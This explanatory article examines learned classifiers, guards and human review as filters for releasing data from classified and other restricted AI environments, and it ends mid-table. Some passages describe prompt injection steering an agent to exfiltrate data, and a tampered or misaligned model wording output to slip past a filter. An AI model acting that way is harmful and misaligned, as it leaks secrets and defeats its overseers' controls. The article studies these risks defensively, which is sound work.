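# Machine-learned classifiers as filters for releasing data from restricted AI environments

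## What does it mean to release data from a restricted AI environment?

A restricted AI environment is a network or data store in which AI systems work on data that only certain people and machines may see. Classified military networks are the oldest example, and hospital record systems and stored chatbot conversations pose much the same problem. The organisations that run these environments usually want to move some of the output to systems with more users and fewer controls, so someone or something must decide what may leave. Human reviewers and rule-based devices have long made that decision. A newer proposal is to use a *learned filter*, which is a classifier, tagger or language model, trained on data, that blocks, edits or approves each item on its way out.

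The *restricted side* is the environment that holds the sensitive data, and the *receiving side* is the less restricted environment that some of the data goes to. Everything that moves between them should pass through a controlled point, the *boundary*.

### One summary, and what else may cross

Suppose an analyst on a classified network has a one-page summary that a language model wrote from forty field reports about a harbour. The analyst wants to paste it into an unclassified AI system that plans relief shipments. Nearly all of the summary is harmless information about channel depth, working cranes and road access. But one clause mentions that a certain berth has been empty every night since March, and a careful reader can infer that somebody watches the berth at night. Before the summary can leave the network, somebody must lower its *label*, the mark that shows how sensitive it is and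 who may receive it. Lowering a label so that data may leave is called *downgrading* or *declassification*.

The harbour is an invented example of a real kind of setting. Setty (2026) reported in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* that the US Department of Defense had announced deals to let AI systems from companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX into its classified networks. Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) put the number of companies at seven.

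Summaries and direct answers to questions are easy to check before release because they are short and a person can read them. Logs are harder to check. An engineer on the receiving side may need them to find a fault, but they include the analyst's questions, which can be as sensitive as the model's replies. Tool calls, the requests that a model sends to other software, also release data whenever that software is outside the environment. For example, a web search for the tides at one harbour on one night reveals an interest in that harbour before any result comes back. Developers may also want whole collections of transcripts to train a model elsewhere, which means releasing thousands of items at once.

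Until recently, the question of releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, hardly arose on classified networks, because the models there answered questions about classified documents without learning from them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays an MIT Technology Review report, based on one defence official, that in March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies such as OpenAI or xAI could train military versions of their models on classified material. The training would use a copy of the model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to test the models first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. Earlier training contracts had covered only older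 computer vision models and commercially available data.

OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which reproduces the opening of the same report, repeats its warning of "unique security risks". The main risk is that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would become part of the model. A text filter can't detect them there, because it searches words for names, markings or subject matter, and a weight file is a very long list of numbers. Nobody can point to the number that holds a particular fact, which shows up only when somebody asks the model the right question. A tester could ask the model many questions and run the filter over the answers, but a clean result would cover only those questions.

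The cautious approach is to give the trained model the same label as the most sensitive data in its training set, keep it on the restricted side, and filter what it writes. This leaves a problem that a filter can at least address. A smaller model trained on the first model's answers needs the same scrutiny, since those answers may contain facts from the sensitive data.

### The rule that a release breaks

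Computer security began with a rule that would forbid the analyst's request. In *Secure Computer Systems*, a report from the research organisation MITRE, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out to certify that no compromise could occur inside a military computer, where a compromise means access to information by someone who lacks the right clearance or the need to know. In their model, the computer's state at each moment consists of which programs have access to which files and what label each program and file carries. Their central theorem, proved by induction, is that if the first state is secure and no step adds an access that the labels forbid, every later state is secure. The first version of the theorem also requires the labels to stay fixed, so it does not cover downgrading.

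In the mature version of the model, which the two men worked out in later reports, a program may not read data above its own level or write to a place below it. The second rule is aimed at software, and a person with a Secret clearance may still send ordinary letters. A program that has read a secret file could copy the contents into a public one, by mistake or by design, and the computer cannot tell from the act of writing whether this is happening, so the rule blocks all such writing. Information can flow from public to secret but never back. Under this rule, the harbour summary cannot leave, and neither could a page on which the same AI model had written only the date.

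Working systems sometimes have to move data to a lower security level, so the Bell-LaPadula model exempts *trusted subjects* from its ban on writing down. A trusted subject is a program that someone has shown will not abuse this exemption. A learned filter that approves releases on its own would have to meet that standard. Bell and LaPadula insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy" in modelling secure systems, which a classifier that is right 99 times in 100 does not offer.

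Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, thought the whole device of trusted programs unnecessarily dangerous, because it admits components that may do anything at all. They wanted a precise policy for how each such component interacts with the rest of the system, and then a proof that the component keeps to it. For the policy language they introduced *noninterference*, which concerns what people can see and leaves aside which files they open. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of commands that users have given, and let *w′* be the same sequence with every command from the restricted group deleted. The restricted group does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*,

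view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w′*).

A later form of the definition suits programs better. Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification*, state it this way: a program is secure if any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the attacker. Take a program of two lines, in which the number of warships in the harbour is secret and the notice is public:

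```
if warships > 0 then notice := "port busy"
else notice := "port quiet"
```

The program fails the test because a run with three warships and a run with none produce different notices. This is the right result, since anyone who reads the notice learns whether warships are in port, even though it contains no number, ship's name or classified word. A filter that looks for sensitive words can miss such a leak because the choice between two harmless sentences can reveal the secret.

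The summary fails noninterference because the model would write a different page if it were given forty different reports. A page that stayed the same whatever the reports contained would pass, but it would be useless. Every useful release from the restricted side therefore fails noninterference. The same is true of systems other than language models. The average of a secret list of salaries depends on the salaries, and a login screen that rejects a wrong password tells the user something about the right one. An organisation needs a way to describe the exceptions it intends to make, and to make no others.

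### Four questions about an exception

*Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) is the standard survey of such exceptions. Researchers had by then proposed many definitions of permitted release, often with no clear relation to one another. The survey groups them by whether they restrict what is released, who releases it, where in the system it is released, or when.

The question of *what* is released has the simplest mathematics. Suppose an organisation will disclose only whether a secret number is odd or even. Then 4 and 6 must look the same to an outsider, but 4 and 7 may look different. A policy of this kind divides the possible secrets into classes, and any two secrets in the same class must lead to the same visible output. Noninterference is the extreme case, in which all secrets belong to one class. For the harbour, any two sets of reports that agree on depth, cranes and roads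 should yield the same page, whatever they record about the berth. This standard is demanding for a language model because anything in its input may affect its choice of words.

A policy that restricts only the content of releases can still fail badly. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If the policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for a different four each time and learn a sixteen-digit number in four purchases, without any single release breaking the rule.

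It also matters who can affect what is released. A passive attacker only observes what comes out, while an active one can also influence the system. A system has robust declassification if an active attacker can learn no more than a passive one. The analyst's request meets this condition if the analyst alone determines what the summary covers, but not if a stranger can steer the model towards the berth.

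*Where* concerns the route. A common form of policy lets information pass from the restricted side to the receiving side only through a declassifier, which formalizes the boundary between them. Even the most accurate filter cannot protect data that leaves by another route, such as a log file. Covert channels, which carry information through system features not meant for that purpose, can also bypass the filter. Under *non-occlusion*, one of the general principles in the survey, a permitted release must not hide another leak.

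*When* data may be released is often the easiest part to state. A shop, for example, hands over a software key after payment. Menz and colleagues use the example of a conference that may publish its list of accepted papers only after the committee has decided. Their programming language attaches a lock to each paper, and code can release the paper only while the lock is open. A harbour summary that is dangerous in April may be harmless in June, once the operation is over. A filter that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

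### Misses, false alarms and where leaks come from

A filter at the boundary can make two kinds of error. A *miss*, or false negative, is a restricted item that the filter releases. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a harmless item that it blocks. Misses are worse because a released summary stays on other people's machines permanently, while somebody can review a blocked one and send it an hour later. False alarms still do harm, because staff who encounter them all day will look for ways around the filter.

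How much of the material is restricted matters as much as the filter's error rates. If 10 of 1,000 summaries a day contain something restricted, a filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest will release one restricted summary a day. It will also block about 50 harmless summaries along with nine restricted ones, so a reviewer who checks the blocked summaries will find mostly mistakes.

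The theory does allow for small probabilities of failure. Sabelfeld and Sands list several definitions of security, including approximate noninterference, under which a system counts as secure if an attacker's chance of telling secrets apart stays below a small constant ε. A filter's measured miss rate differs from ε, which limits what an attacker can achieve. The miss rate is an average over the items the testers happened to collect, and how well it predicts future misses depends on who or what produces the next item.

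The simplest leaks are accidental. The model includes the empty berth because it appeared in the reports and seemed relevant, and nobody intended a leak. Future accidents will probably resemble past ones, so testing on past data is informative about them.

An outsider without access to the restricted side can also cause a leak by planting content that ends up there. Zhang (2026) describes how text in a file or a retrieved web page can steer an agent into sending its working data to a remote address. In the harbour case, the outsider might put a line meant for the model, not the analyst, in a field report or in a news article that somebody imports. Zhang's *Agent libOS*, a design for running AI agents under strict permissions, belongs to a family of systems that label the data an agent handles and check the labels before anything leaves. Zhang does not claim that the design prevents planted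 text from changing the agent's plan or stops a trusted recipient from passing data on after delivery.

The remaining source of leaks is a person or model on the restricted side that deliberately shapes the output. A disloyal analyst knows the secret and can choose the wording of the summary. A model that someone has tampered with, or that has acquired unwanted aims in training, is in the same position and writes far more text. Either may know the filter and write to get past it, so the miss rate on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how many of these leaks the filter will miss. An outsider who plants content is an intermediate case, able to influence the output but often unable to see the secret or the result. A claim that a filter is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which source of leaks it covers.

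### Two ways for a release to be wrong

If the harbour summary is released and does harm, the policy may have forbidden any mention of surveillance and the filter failed to recognise the clause about the berth. Or the policy may have forbidden only ships' names and map coordinates, and the filter correctly released a page that contained neither. Better training data might fix the first failure but not the second.

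Goguen and Meseguer insisted on this separation. They described four stages: identify a community's security needs, express them as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical. Their approach excluded what they called the aggregation problem, in which someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. This is mostly a policy problem. Forty summaries may each be fit for release but together show which harbours somebody is watching, and a filter that judges one page at a time can release them all while applying its policy perfectly.

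Whether the policy is right and whether the filter applies it are thus separate questions, and evidence on one is of little use in answering the other. With a learned filter, they are hard to answer separately. If developers train it on human reviewers' past decisions, the policy exists only as those examples, including the reviewers' inconsistencies and mistakes. When such a filter releases the empty berth, an investigator has no written rule to check the decision against, and may be unable to tell whether the filter departed from the policy or had learned it correctly. Older devices called guards check each item at the boundary against an explicit release policy, so the investigator can at least read the rule.

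## How are release decisions made without machine learning?

Military networks have used guards since the late 1970s. One early guard passed outgoing email from a classified system to a human reviewer, and later designs automated part of the review. Officials now call guards and similar devices *cross-domain solutions*, where a domain is a network or system with a single set of security rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) gives the official Australian definition, which requires such a system to enforce its data flow policies "with a high level of trust".

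A guard looks like a firewall from outside, but Adam (2024), in the US Department of Defense briefing *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, distinguished the two. A firewall connects networks at the same security level, while a guard connects networks at different levels, allows only a few services such as email and file transfer, and filters the content of what passes. A guard also blocks data by default. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes a device that stops all flow between the two sides unless a rule allows it.

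### One message through a guard

Suppose the analyst from the harbour example puts the summary into a form, because the guard accepts only forms:

```
label:    UNCLASSIFIED
port:     H-114
depth_m:  11.5
cranes:   4
remarks:  Road access good. Berth 6 empty
          every night since March.
```

*Security and Privacy Controls*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of safeguards for government systems, describes the checks this form goes through. Its control AC-4 covers the flow of information between systems. AC-4 has a long list of optional additions, called enhancements, most of them written with cross-domain devices in mind. Different products run the checks in different orders.

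The guard has a separate network connection on each side and never joins the two. It receives the form over one connection and extracts the content. If the content passes, the guard puts it in a new message and sends that over the other connection. None of the original network packets crosses, so nobody can use their headers to carry data out. NIST also wants the guard to identify the sender and the receiver, so that an investigator can trace a violation to a person or an organisation.

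The guard then parses the message, splitting it into parts that it has rules for. This is easy with a five-line form but hard with an office document, which can contain a spreadsheet that contains a picture. NIST forbids nesting deeper than the inspection tools can follow. The guard must also decrypt or block encrypted content, and NIST extends this requirement to any encoding that the filters do not recognise.

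The guard then compares each part with a specification of everything that part may contain. The port must be a code from a fixed list, the depth a number between, say, 0 and 40, and the number of cranes a whole number. The guard also examines a file's content, because a file name doesn't prove the file's type. These rules are strict because the guard blocks anything they don't explicitly allow, including content nobody anticipated. For the remarks, however, a format rule can do little more than limit the length and the set of characters. NIST acknowledges that unstructured data, which includes prose and images, is poorly suited to rules about how sensitive its content is.

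The label check compares the item's label with the destination's and blocks any transfer to a lower level. The analyst has marked the form unclassified and the receiving network is also unclassified, so the form passes.

After that, the guard searches the text for forbidden words, such as code names, ships' names and classification markings. Administrators keep this list and can change it to suit the policy. "Berth" is not on the list. If someone added it, the guard would stop a large share of harbour reports.

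Some guards also change what they release. They can mask a name, round a number or delete a field. They can also convert the whole item into a plain internal format and generate a new file from it. NIST rates this conversion among the most effective defences against attacks and large classes of data theft. It removes anything in the old file that the specification doesn't provide for, such as deleted text that remains in a document's editing history. The sentence about the berth passes through unchanged, since it is ordinary text in a field meant for ordinary text.

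NIST has a separate enhancement on sanitisation, which is meant to reduce both spills of sensitive information and messages hidden by steganography, among other things. Its explanation is of little help with a form like this one, because it defines sanitisation as irreversibly destroying data on a storage device.

If any check fails, the guard blocks the item, removes or changes the offending part, or quarantines the item. It records each check and its result so staff can see why it altered or refused a message. If every check succeeds and the policy doesn't require human review, the guard releases the form with the berth in it.

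The organisation could prevent this leak by replacing the remarks with a menu for rating road access as good, fair or poor. Much of a guard's reliability comes from design choices like this, because a form with no free text gives people few ways to reveal something sensitive by accident. But the relief planners would lose any useful remark that the menu didn't cover.

### Human review

NIST wants organisations to write rules for every decision that can be automated. Human reviewers handle the other cases or work alongside the filters. Australian rules rely more on review. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), part of the government's security manual, requires a "trustworthy source" to review and authorise all data before it leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. The trustworthy source is typically the chief information security officer or a delegate, but may also be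 a service that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised.

The reviewer attaches a digital signature to the approved data. If someone then exports the data by hand, such as on a removable drive, a further check verifies the signature, looks for markings unsuitable for the destination, and searches all the text for keywords. Anything that fails goes into quarantine until someone reviews it. Ideally, the log of each transfer shows who authorised it, what went where, when, why and how. For Secret and Top Secret systems, staff must verify the whole log at least once a month.

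The signature ties the approval to one exact text, so nobody can add a sentence afterwards without invalidating it. The signature does not show that the reviewer read the text carefully or understood it. The monthly check can expose a person who exports far more than their colleagues, but only after the data has left.

Only a good reviewer might stop the mention of the berth from being released, and only if that reviewer knows that the watch on the harbour is secret. Someone cleared to handle the document but unfamiliar with the operation would see only a remark about where ships can moor. Review also takes time. If each summary takes three minutes, reviewing 1,000 a day takes 50 hours, which is full-time work for more than six people. The Australian rules on data transfers set no maximum error rate for reviewers, so an organisation that wants to know whether a learned filter would do better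 has to measure its own reviewers' error rate first.

### What officials require of the filters

Officials also want to be sure that no item can skip a filter or get through because a filter has crashed. The usual principle is that filters should be redundant, independent, always invoked and non-bypassable. NIST's enhancements include all four ideas.

Redundancy means that more than one filter examines each type of data. Independence means that the filters use different code and run as separate processes. NIST's example is a pair of filters for JPEG images built on software libraries from different vendors, so that a bug in one library is unlikely to be in the other. This protects against programming errors. It does not protect against an error in the policy, because two word-search programs from different companies will both release the berth if they work from the same list. (How much a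 second filter reduces the risk depends on how often the two fail together.)

To ensure that filters always run, NIST recommends a linear pipeline, in which each item passes through every filter in turn. With parallel arrangements for a single type of data, an item could miss a filter. Separate software, called an orchestration engine, confirms that every filter finished without an error and in the right order. A filter that stops unexpectedly has not approved anything, and the engine has to distinguish this from an ordinary refusal. The process that carries items from one pipeline to another only checks that each item has completed its filtering and passes it on. Its designers keep it very simple to be confident that it works.

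A learned filter could be one step in such a pipeline without disrupting the other steps. The pipeline would guarantee that the filter ran on every item, but not that its outputs were correct.

AC-4 leaves many decisions to the organisation that adopts it. The enhancement on human review, for example, has blanks where the organisation fills in which flows need review and under what conditions. In the United States, more specific requirements come from a programme called Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes it as a strategy for improving the design, assessment and use of cross-domain devices. The programme applies to every such device that protects US classified information and to those for sale abroad. The detailed requirements are on government networks, so outsiders can see how the testing works but not what a filter must achieve to pass.

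According to Adam, testers in a full laboratory assessment try all the features of a device, whether or not the customer intends to use them. After an update they test everything that has changed since the last assessment, and after a repair they test the repair. Rule sets are tested separately, and there is further testing at the site where the device will operate. A device must be on the approved list before it can be used on the Defense Department's classified networks. Once installed, it needs regular patches and a new accreditation every year, and the requirements change annually to reflect new threats. A customer who needs an entirely new device should expect to spend at least two to five years and millions of dollars.

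This scheme works best when engineers can tell what an update changed. If they add a word to a list, they know which messages the new rule affects. Retraining a classifier may alter its decision on any message, so engineers would have no obvious way to limit a test to the changes.

X-ARBITOR, a device from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), has been through the process. According to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, it underwent months of laboratory assessment before the NSA's office added it to the list. It inspects, sanitises and transfers data in both directions between many networks at once, and handles both highly structured data and complex files such as Microsoft Office documents and PDFs. The "X-ARB" in its name stands for "X-domain Agile Rules-Based".

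British guidance has moved away from the idea of a single device at the boundary. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) earlier published 13 principles for these devices, and UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reported that each describes a protection against a given type of attack. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) asks organisations to start from the data flows they need and the risks in each. It is meant for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer badly from one, including those outside defence and intelligence. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the centre now describes cross-domain work as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and is retiring its original design patterns for importing and exporting data.

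### Why complex downgrading is hard to certify

An engineer can completely specify a check that a depth lies between 0 and 40, but removing everything sensitive from a map, a video or a training exercise is a much larger task. In *Composing Cross-Domain Solutions*, a 2012 paper from the research institute SRI International, Gehani and Ciocarlie argued that certification could not keep up with this growth in complexity.

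Their example of simple downgrading is GPS. The US government used to add a pseudorandom error to part of the signal, so that civilians, and therefore adversaries, got a less accurate position. It was easy to verify that the system met its specification. Differential GPS later got around this error by having a receiver at a known location calculate it and broadcast the correction to everyone nearby. The downgrading still met its specification, but it no longer hid much. Policies had to become more complicated in response, and also had to cover more kinds of data and more groups of recipients.

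Complex components are expensive to certify. Developers must follow a structured design process and supply detailed requirements and specifications, proofs of correctness, full documentation and enough test cases to cover the component's behaviour. All of this work grows with the size of the component. At the time, deploying a cross-domain device took months to years, while the US Navy wanted to set up training events with coalition partners in a month and some US-only events in a week or a day.

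Gehani and Ciocarlie proposed splitting the work until each piece was small enough to certify. They borrowed the method from MILS (multiple independent levels of security), an approach to secure design. The designer draws the system as boxes that process data, joined by arrows that show where data may flow. If the designer cannot make the case that a box is secure, they divide it into smaller ones. A *separation kernel*, a minimal piece of system software, keeps the boxes apart so that they interact only along the arrows. To sanitise location data, for instance, one filter deletes forbidden names from a map and another alters the GPS coordinates. Developers can specify and verify each filter separately and reuse it in later devices.

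Splitting creates a new difficulty, which is that parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. A map without a base's name still gives the base away if the coordinates beside it are too precise. The paper's remedy was to require of each filter a mathematical guarantee that survives combination, and it chose differential privacy. Let *S* and *S′* be two streams of data that differ only in whether they contain certain sensitive items. A filter *A* satisfies the guarantee with parameter ε if, for every possible output σ,

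e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[*A*(*S*) = σ] / Pr[*A*(*S′*) = σ] ≤ e^ε.

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and an observer of the output can hardly tell whether the sensitive items were in the stream. Two filters with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together have at worst ε₁ + ε₂, so the guarantee weakens as filters are combined. Ten filters with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 1, at which an output may be up to 2.7 times as likely with the sensitive items as without them.

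The paper argued for a design but had no working device to support it. It conjectured that the privacy theory's model of an attacker, who watches every output as it appears, could also apply to guards. It also assumed that data comes in fixed-format messages, where each field has a known type and range. The first four lines of the harbour form fit that assumption, but the remarks do not, because no filter for a single word can find the secret in them. "Berth", "empty", "night" and "March" are each harmless, and only their combination in one sentence reveals the surveillance.

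### Who checks the label?

The guard released the harbour form partly because it was marked "UNCLASSIFIED" at the top. Engineers can build a guard with a small trusted core and independent filters, test it in a laboratory for months, and be confident that it will release only items labelled unclassified. In practice it is much harder to be confident that the labels are correct, and this is the weak point of the arrangement.

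NIST raises the issue in its enhancement on metadata, which includes labels. It says organisations should consider whether the metadata is accurate, whether anyone could have changed it without permission, and how firmly it is bound to the data. Digital signatures deal well with tampering and binding, but they don't show whether a label was correct when it was signed.

People mislabel documents by leaving the default value in a template, copying a paragraph from a secret document into an unclassified one, or adding a sentence to a correctly marked document without updating its label. A computer can avoid labels that are too low by giving every new document the highest label among its sources, but then hardly anything an AI model writes from sources with different labels can be released until somebody lowers its label. Doing that properly requires judging what the text reveals, which the guard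 could not do.

Guards also check documents against word lists, partly to catch wrong labels. If a document marked unclassified contains the code name of a secret operation, the label is probably wrong, and the guard can hold the document back. This search catches only listed words, so researchers have tried to replace the list with a classifier that learns from past documents which words are associated with classified content. We found no official requirement or approved product from 2025 or 2026 that lets a learned component authorise a release.

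## How does a learned classifier decide what to release, and how often is it wrong?

To build a learned filter, developers collect documents that people have already judged, and a training program finds combinations of words that tend to separate the restricted ones from the rest. If earlier secret reports often mentioned berths, nights and dates together, the filter may block the remark about the berth even though nobody wrote a rule about it. A word list can't catch it because no single word in the remark is secret.

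### Three forms of learned filter

The simplest form is a classifier that takes a whole document and produces one number. A common version only counts words. If word *i* appears *xᵢ* times and has weight *wᵢ*, then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))),

where *b* is a constant. The score always lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *b* and the weights until documents that people labelled restricted score near 1 and the others near 0. The organisation then chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks everything that scores above it.

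Suppose *b* is −4 and "berth", "empty", "night" and "March" each have a weight of 1.2. A text with only one of these words scores 0.06, and a text with all four scores 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the remark about the berth and releases texts that merely mention a berth. It also blocks a tourist's complaint about an empty berth on the night ferry in March, because it counts words without considering what the sentence means. If the remark is one line in a long summary, words with negative weights elsewhere can pull the score below the threshold. Classifiers built on language models take word order and context into account, which helps them distinguish the complaint from the remark, but they still give the whole summary a single score.

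The training labels are people's judgements about whole documents, and they are hard to get. *The Contrastive Credibility Propagation Algorithm in Action*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a classifier for company documents. It has one class for harmless text and several for sensitive text, such as medical records, lawsuits and source code. The developers cannot read the private documents it will handle, so they label public or synthetic ones, and the mix of documents in real traffic may be quite different. Governments have a similar problem. According to *DISC*, which presents a dataset for security classification, researchers have had to build such datasets from declassified, published or leaked government documents. A filter trained on declassified documents learns from material that officials no longer think needs protecting.

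A *tagger* works on parts of a document. It is trained on passages that people have highlighted, and it gives each word or phrase a score. The software deletes or masks whatever scores above the threshold, and the rest of the page can then be released. Lowering the threshold removes more secrets but also more harmless text. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 did this job on posts from an online education forum. It found 95 per cent of the identifying details but often removed too much. A tagger trained on names and dates would delete "March" from the harbour summary but leave the mention of the empty berth.

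The third form is a language model that rewrites the page according to an instruction. It needs no labelled examples to start, although developers can use them to improve the instruction or train the model further. A good rewriter might turn the remark into "Berth 6 is available", which tells the relief planners what they need without revealing that anybody watched the berth. The rewriter produces no score to compare with a threshold, so the wording of the instruction determines how strict it is, unless a separate classifier scores each new page. A rewriter can also add things that were not in the original, so somebody has to check the result for accuracy as well as for secrets.

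### The Norwegian experiments

Researchers at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, studied learned filters for military guards between 2015 and 2017 to solve the problem of wrong labels. Kongsgård's doctoral thesis, *Data Loss Prevention for Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (2017), pointed out that existing systems assume users are honest and always label their files correctly. FFI's *Information sharing across security domains* names two kinds of evidence for checking a label, the document's content and its origin.

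The first experiments classified data by its content. Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Security Classification by Machine Learning for Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, observed that most data on a defence network has no label, so they trained classifiers to suggest labels as an aid to the people who assign them. Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Security Classification with Lasso*, used a statistical technique that gives most words a weight of exactly zero, which leaves a short list of words that an official can read and question. The study cites the Digital National Security Archive, a collection of declassified American documents that later researchers also used for training data.

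Content alone is weak evidence of sensitivity once somebody has summarised or rewritten a document, or pasted a paragraph from it into another. *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds a record of every document that enters an environment. When somebody tries to export a new document, the system uses this record to judge how sensitive the document is likely to be. An "unclassified" label looks doubtful if the environment has just received secret reports on the same subject. In tests, the record improved the detection of wrongly labelled documents, including rewritten and summarised ones.

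In *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (2017), Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues proposed replacing a guard's hand-written word lists with such a classifier. They demonstrated it on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents, and warned that a carelessly designed version could be manipulated.

The idea suits AI systems because software can log which documents a model had in its input when it wrote a page. For the harbour summary, the log would list the forty field reports. But a page's origin isn't enough to decide whether to release it. Every summary resembles its sources, so a filter that relies heavily on that resemblance will block the crane count along with the berth. The log is more useful for deciding which pages to check more closely.

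Sariçiçek and Dener (2026) built a security classifier on DeBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, and suggested using it when data moves between networks with different security classifications.

### A million diplomatic cables

The best large-scale figures come from American diplomatic cables, the secure messages between the State Department and its embassies. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) describes classifiers trained on nearly a million cables from the 1970s. Each cable's label was the marking given by the official who wrote it: secret, confidential, limited official use or unclassified.

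The classifiers used word counts from the message and subject line, along with the sender, recipient, responsible office and topic codes. All of this was available before a cable was sent, so the test resembled a real decision about a new message. The researchers tried twelve types of classifier and combined the best seven, with a different weight for each. The combination found 90 per cent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 per cent false positives. The words of the message were the most useful evidence. With only the sender and recipient, a classifier could find 95 per cent of the sensitive cables, but a third of the cables it flagged were harmless.

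Souza and colleagues seem to have calculated the 11 per cent as the share of flagged cables that were harmless, whereas a false alarm rate is usually the share of harmless cables that were flagged. Their figure depends heavily on how much of the collection is classified, and that proportion was unusually high because archivists had discarded large groups of routine cables about visas, personnel and finance. In an ordinary day's traffic, a larger share of the messages the same classifiers flagged would be harmless. The collection also contained nothing marked Top Secret, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on the most sensitive messages.

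The researchers found that many of the apparent errors were human mistakes in labeling. Hundreds of apparent false alarms were cables wrongly recorded as unclassified, including a confidential report on Japanese concerns about American inspection of nuclear facilities. Some cables had arrived marked secret and been forwarded to another post as unclassified. In other cases, the original decision to leave the cable unclassified was probably wrong. Experts with security clearances thought that one unclassified cable, which reported what a confidential informant had said about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son, would have been highly sensitive at the time.

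The classifiers also made errors that relabelling would not fix. A travel reservation, like the empty berth, looks innocuous without context, and the cable does not mention that the traveller is on a sensitive mission.

Souza and colleagues concluded that the consistency of human decisions limits the accuracy of a classifier trained on them. They had particular trouble with "limited official use", which had no clear definition, and got better results when they left it out.

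### What agreement with reviewers leaves out

The State Department has since used a classifier on real decisions. American agencies must review their permanent classified records after 25 years and decide which ones are *exempt* from declassification because they still need protection. Charlston, who heads the division that does this for the department, described the method in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then compared its output with reviewers' decisions about cables from 1997.

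The model gives each cable a score, and the department sets two thresholds. Cables with very low scores go into a pile for release, cables with very high scores stay classified, and people review everything in between. Stein (2023), in *Using Machine Learning for Document Reviews and Searches*, a presentation by the official in charge, gave the results for 78,023 cables from 1997:

| Model's output | Cables | Same as reviewers | Different from reviewers |
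|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify (score of 0.01 or less) | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Keep classified (score of 0.90 or more) | 883 | 719 | 164 |
| No decision | 28,433 | – | – |

The model agreed with the reviewers on 98.97 per cent of the cables that it decided, but this figure is high partly because only 3.47 per cent of all the cables were exempt. As Stein acknowledges in the slides, a program that released every cable, including all the exempt ones, would agree with the reviewers 96.53 per cent of the time.

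The share of exempt cables that the model would have released is more informative, and an official who hears "99 per cent agreement" is unlikely to guess it. Of about 2,707 exempt cables, the model put 346 (13 per cent) in the release pile, correctly withheld 719 (27 per cent), and left about 61 per cent for people to decide. The model was still useful, since exempt cables made up only 0.71 per cent of its release pile, about a fifth of their share in the whole collection.

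An agreement rate also counts all mistakes equally, although releasing one cable that names an informant may do more harm than releasing a hundred that embarrass a retired ambassador. And it measures accuracy only if the reviewers were right. Some of the 346 cables may have needed no protection, and some of the 48,361 may contain secrets that both the reviewers and the model missed, which comparing their decisions can't detect. At a public event in October 2023, which Federal News Network covered, Stein said that some of the disagreements were problems with the data rather than errors of review. According to the American Historical Association article, the software was drawing attention to human inconsistencies and errors.

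The department next applied the model to 121,536 cables from 1998. Some topics were new and some old sensitivities had changed, so reviewers first judged a sample by hand and the data scientists retrained the model on it. The model then finished in 20 minutes a job that normally takes the staff a year. It put 72,891 cables in the release pile, marked 1,427 as exempt and left 47,218 undecided. If the error rate for 1997 still applied, the release pile contained about 520 cables that should have been exempt, before human checks. Reviewers confirm the model's results and make the final decision.

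These cables were well suited to a classifier because their format had barely changed for years and the department had a large stock of past decisions for it to learn from. Stein said that the technology "starts to struggle a little bit" with PDFs, photographs and videos. Summaries by AI models are text, like the cables, but no government has decades of reviewed examples of them. They may also describe last week's operations, and a mistake about those is likely to do far more damage than a mistake about events 25 years ago.

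### When restricted items are rare

The cables were also favourable because more than 3 in 100 were exempt. The proportion may be much lower in the output of a busy AI system. Suppose the system produces 1,000,000 items, of which 0.1 per cent are restricted. Suppose also that the filter catches 99 per cent of restricted items (its *recall*) and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones.

Suppose a filter screens a million items, of which 1,000 are restricted, and correctly classifies 99 per cent of both the restricted and the harmless items. It catches 990 restricted items and releases the other 10. It also blocks 9,990 harmless items, so only 9 per cent of the 10,980 blocked items are restricted. If reviewers spend three minutes on each blocked item, checking them all takes 549 hours.

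Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table shows this tradeoff, assuming that the scores of restricted and harmless items follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the example above.

| Harmless items blocked | Restricted items released | Restricted share of blocked items |
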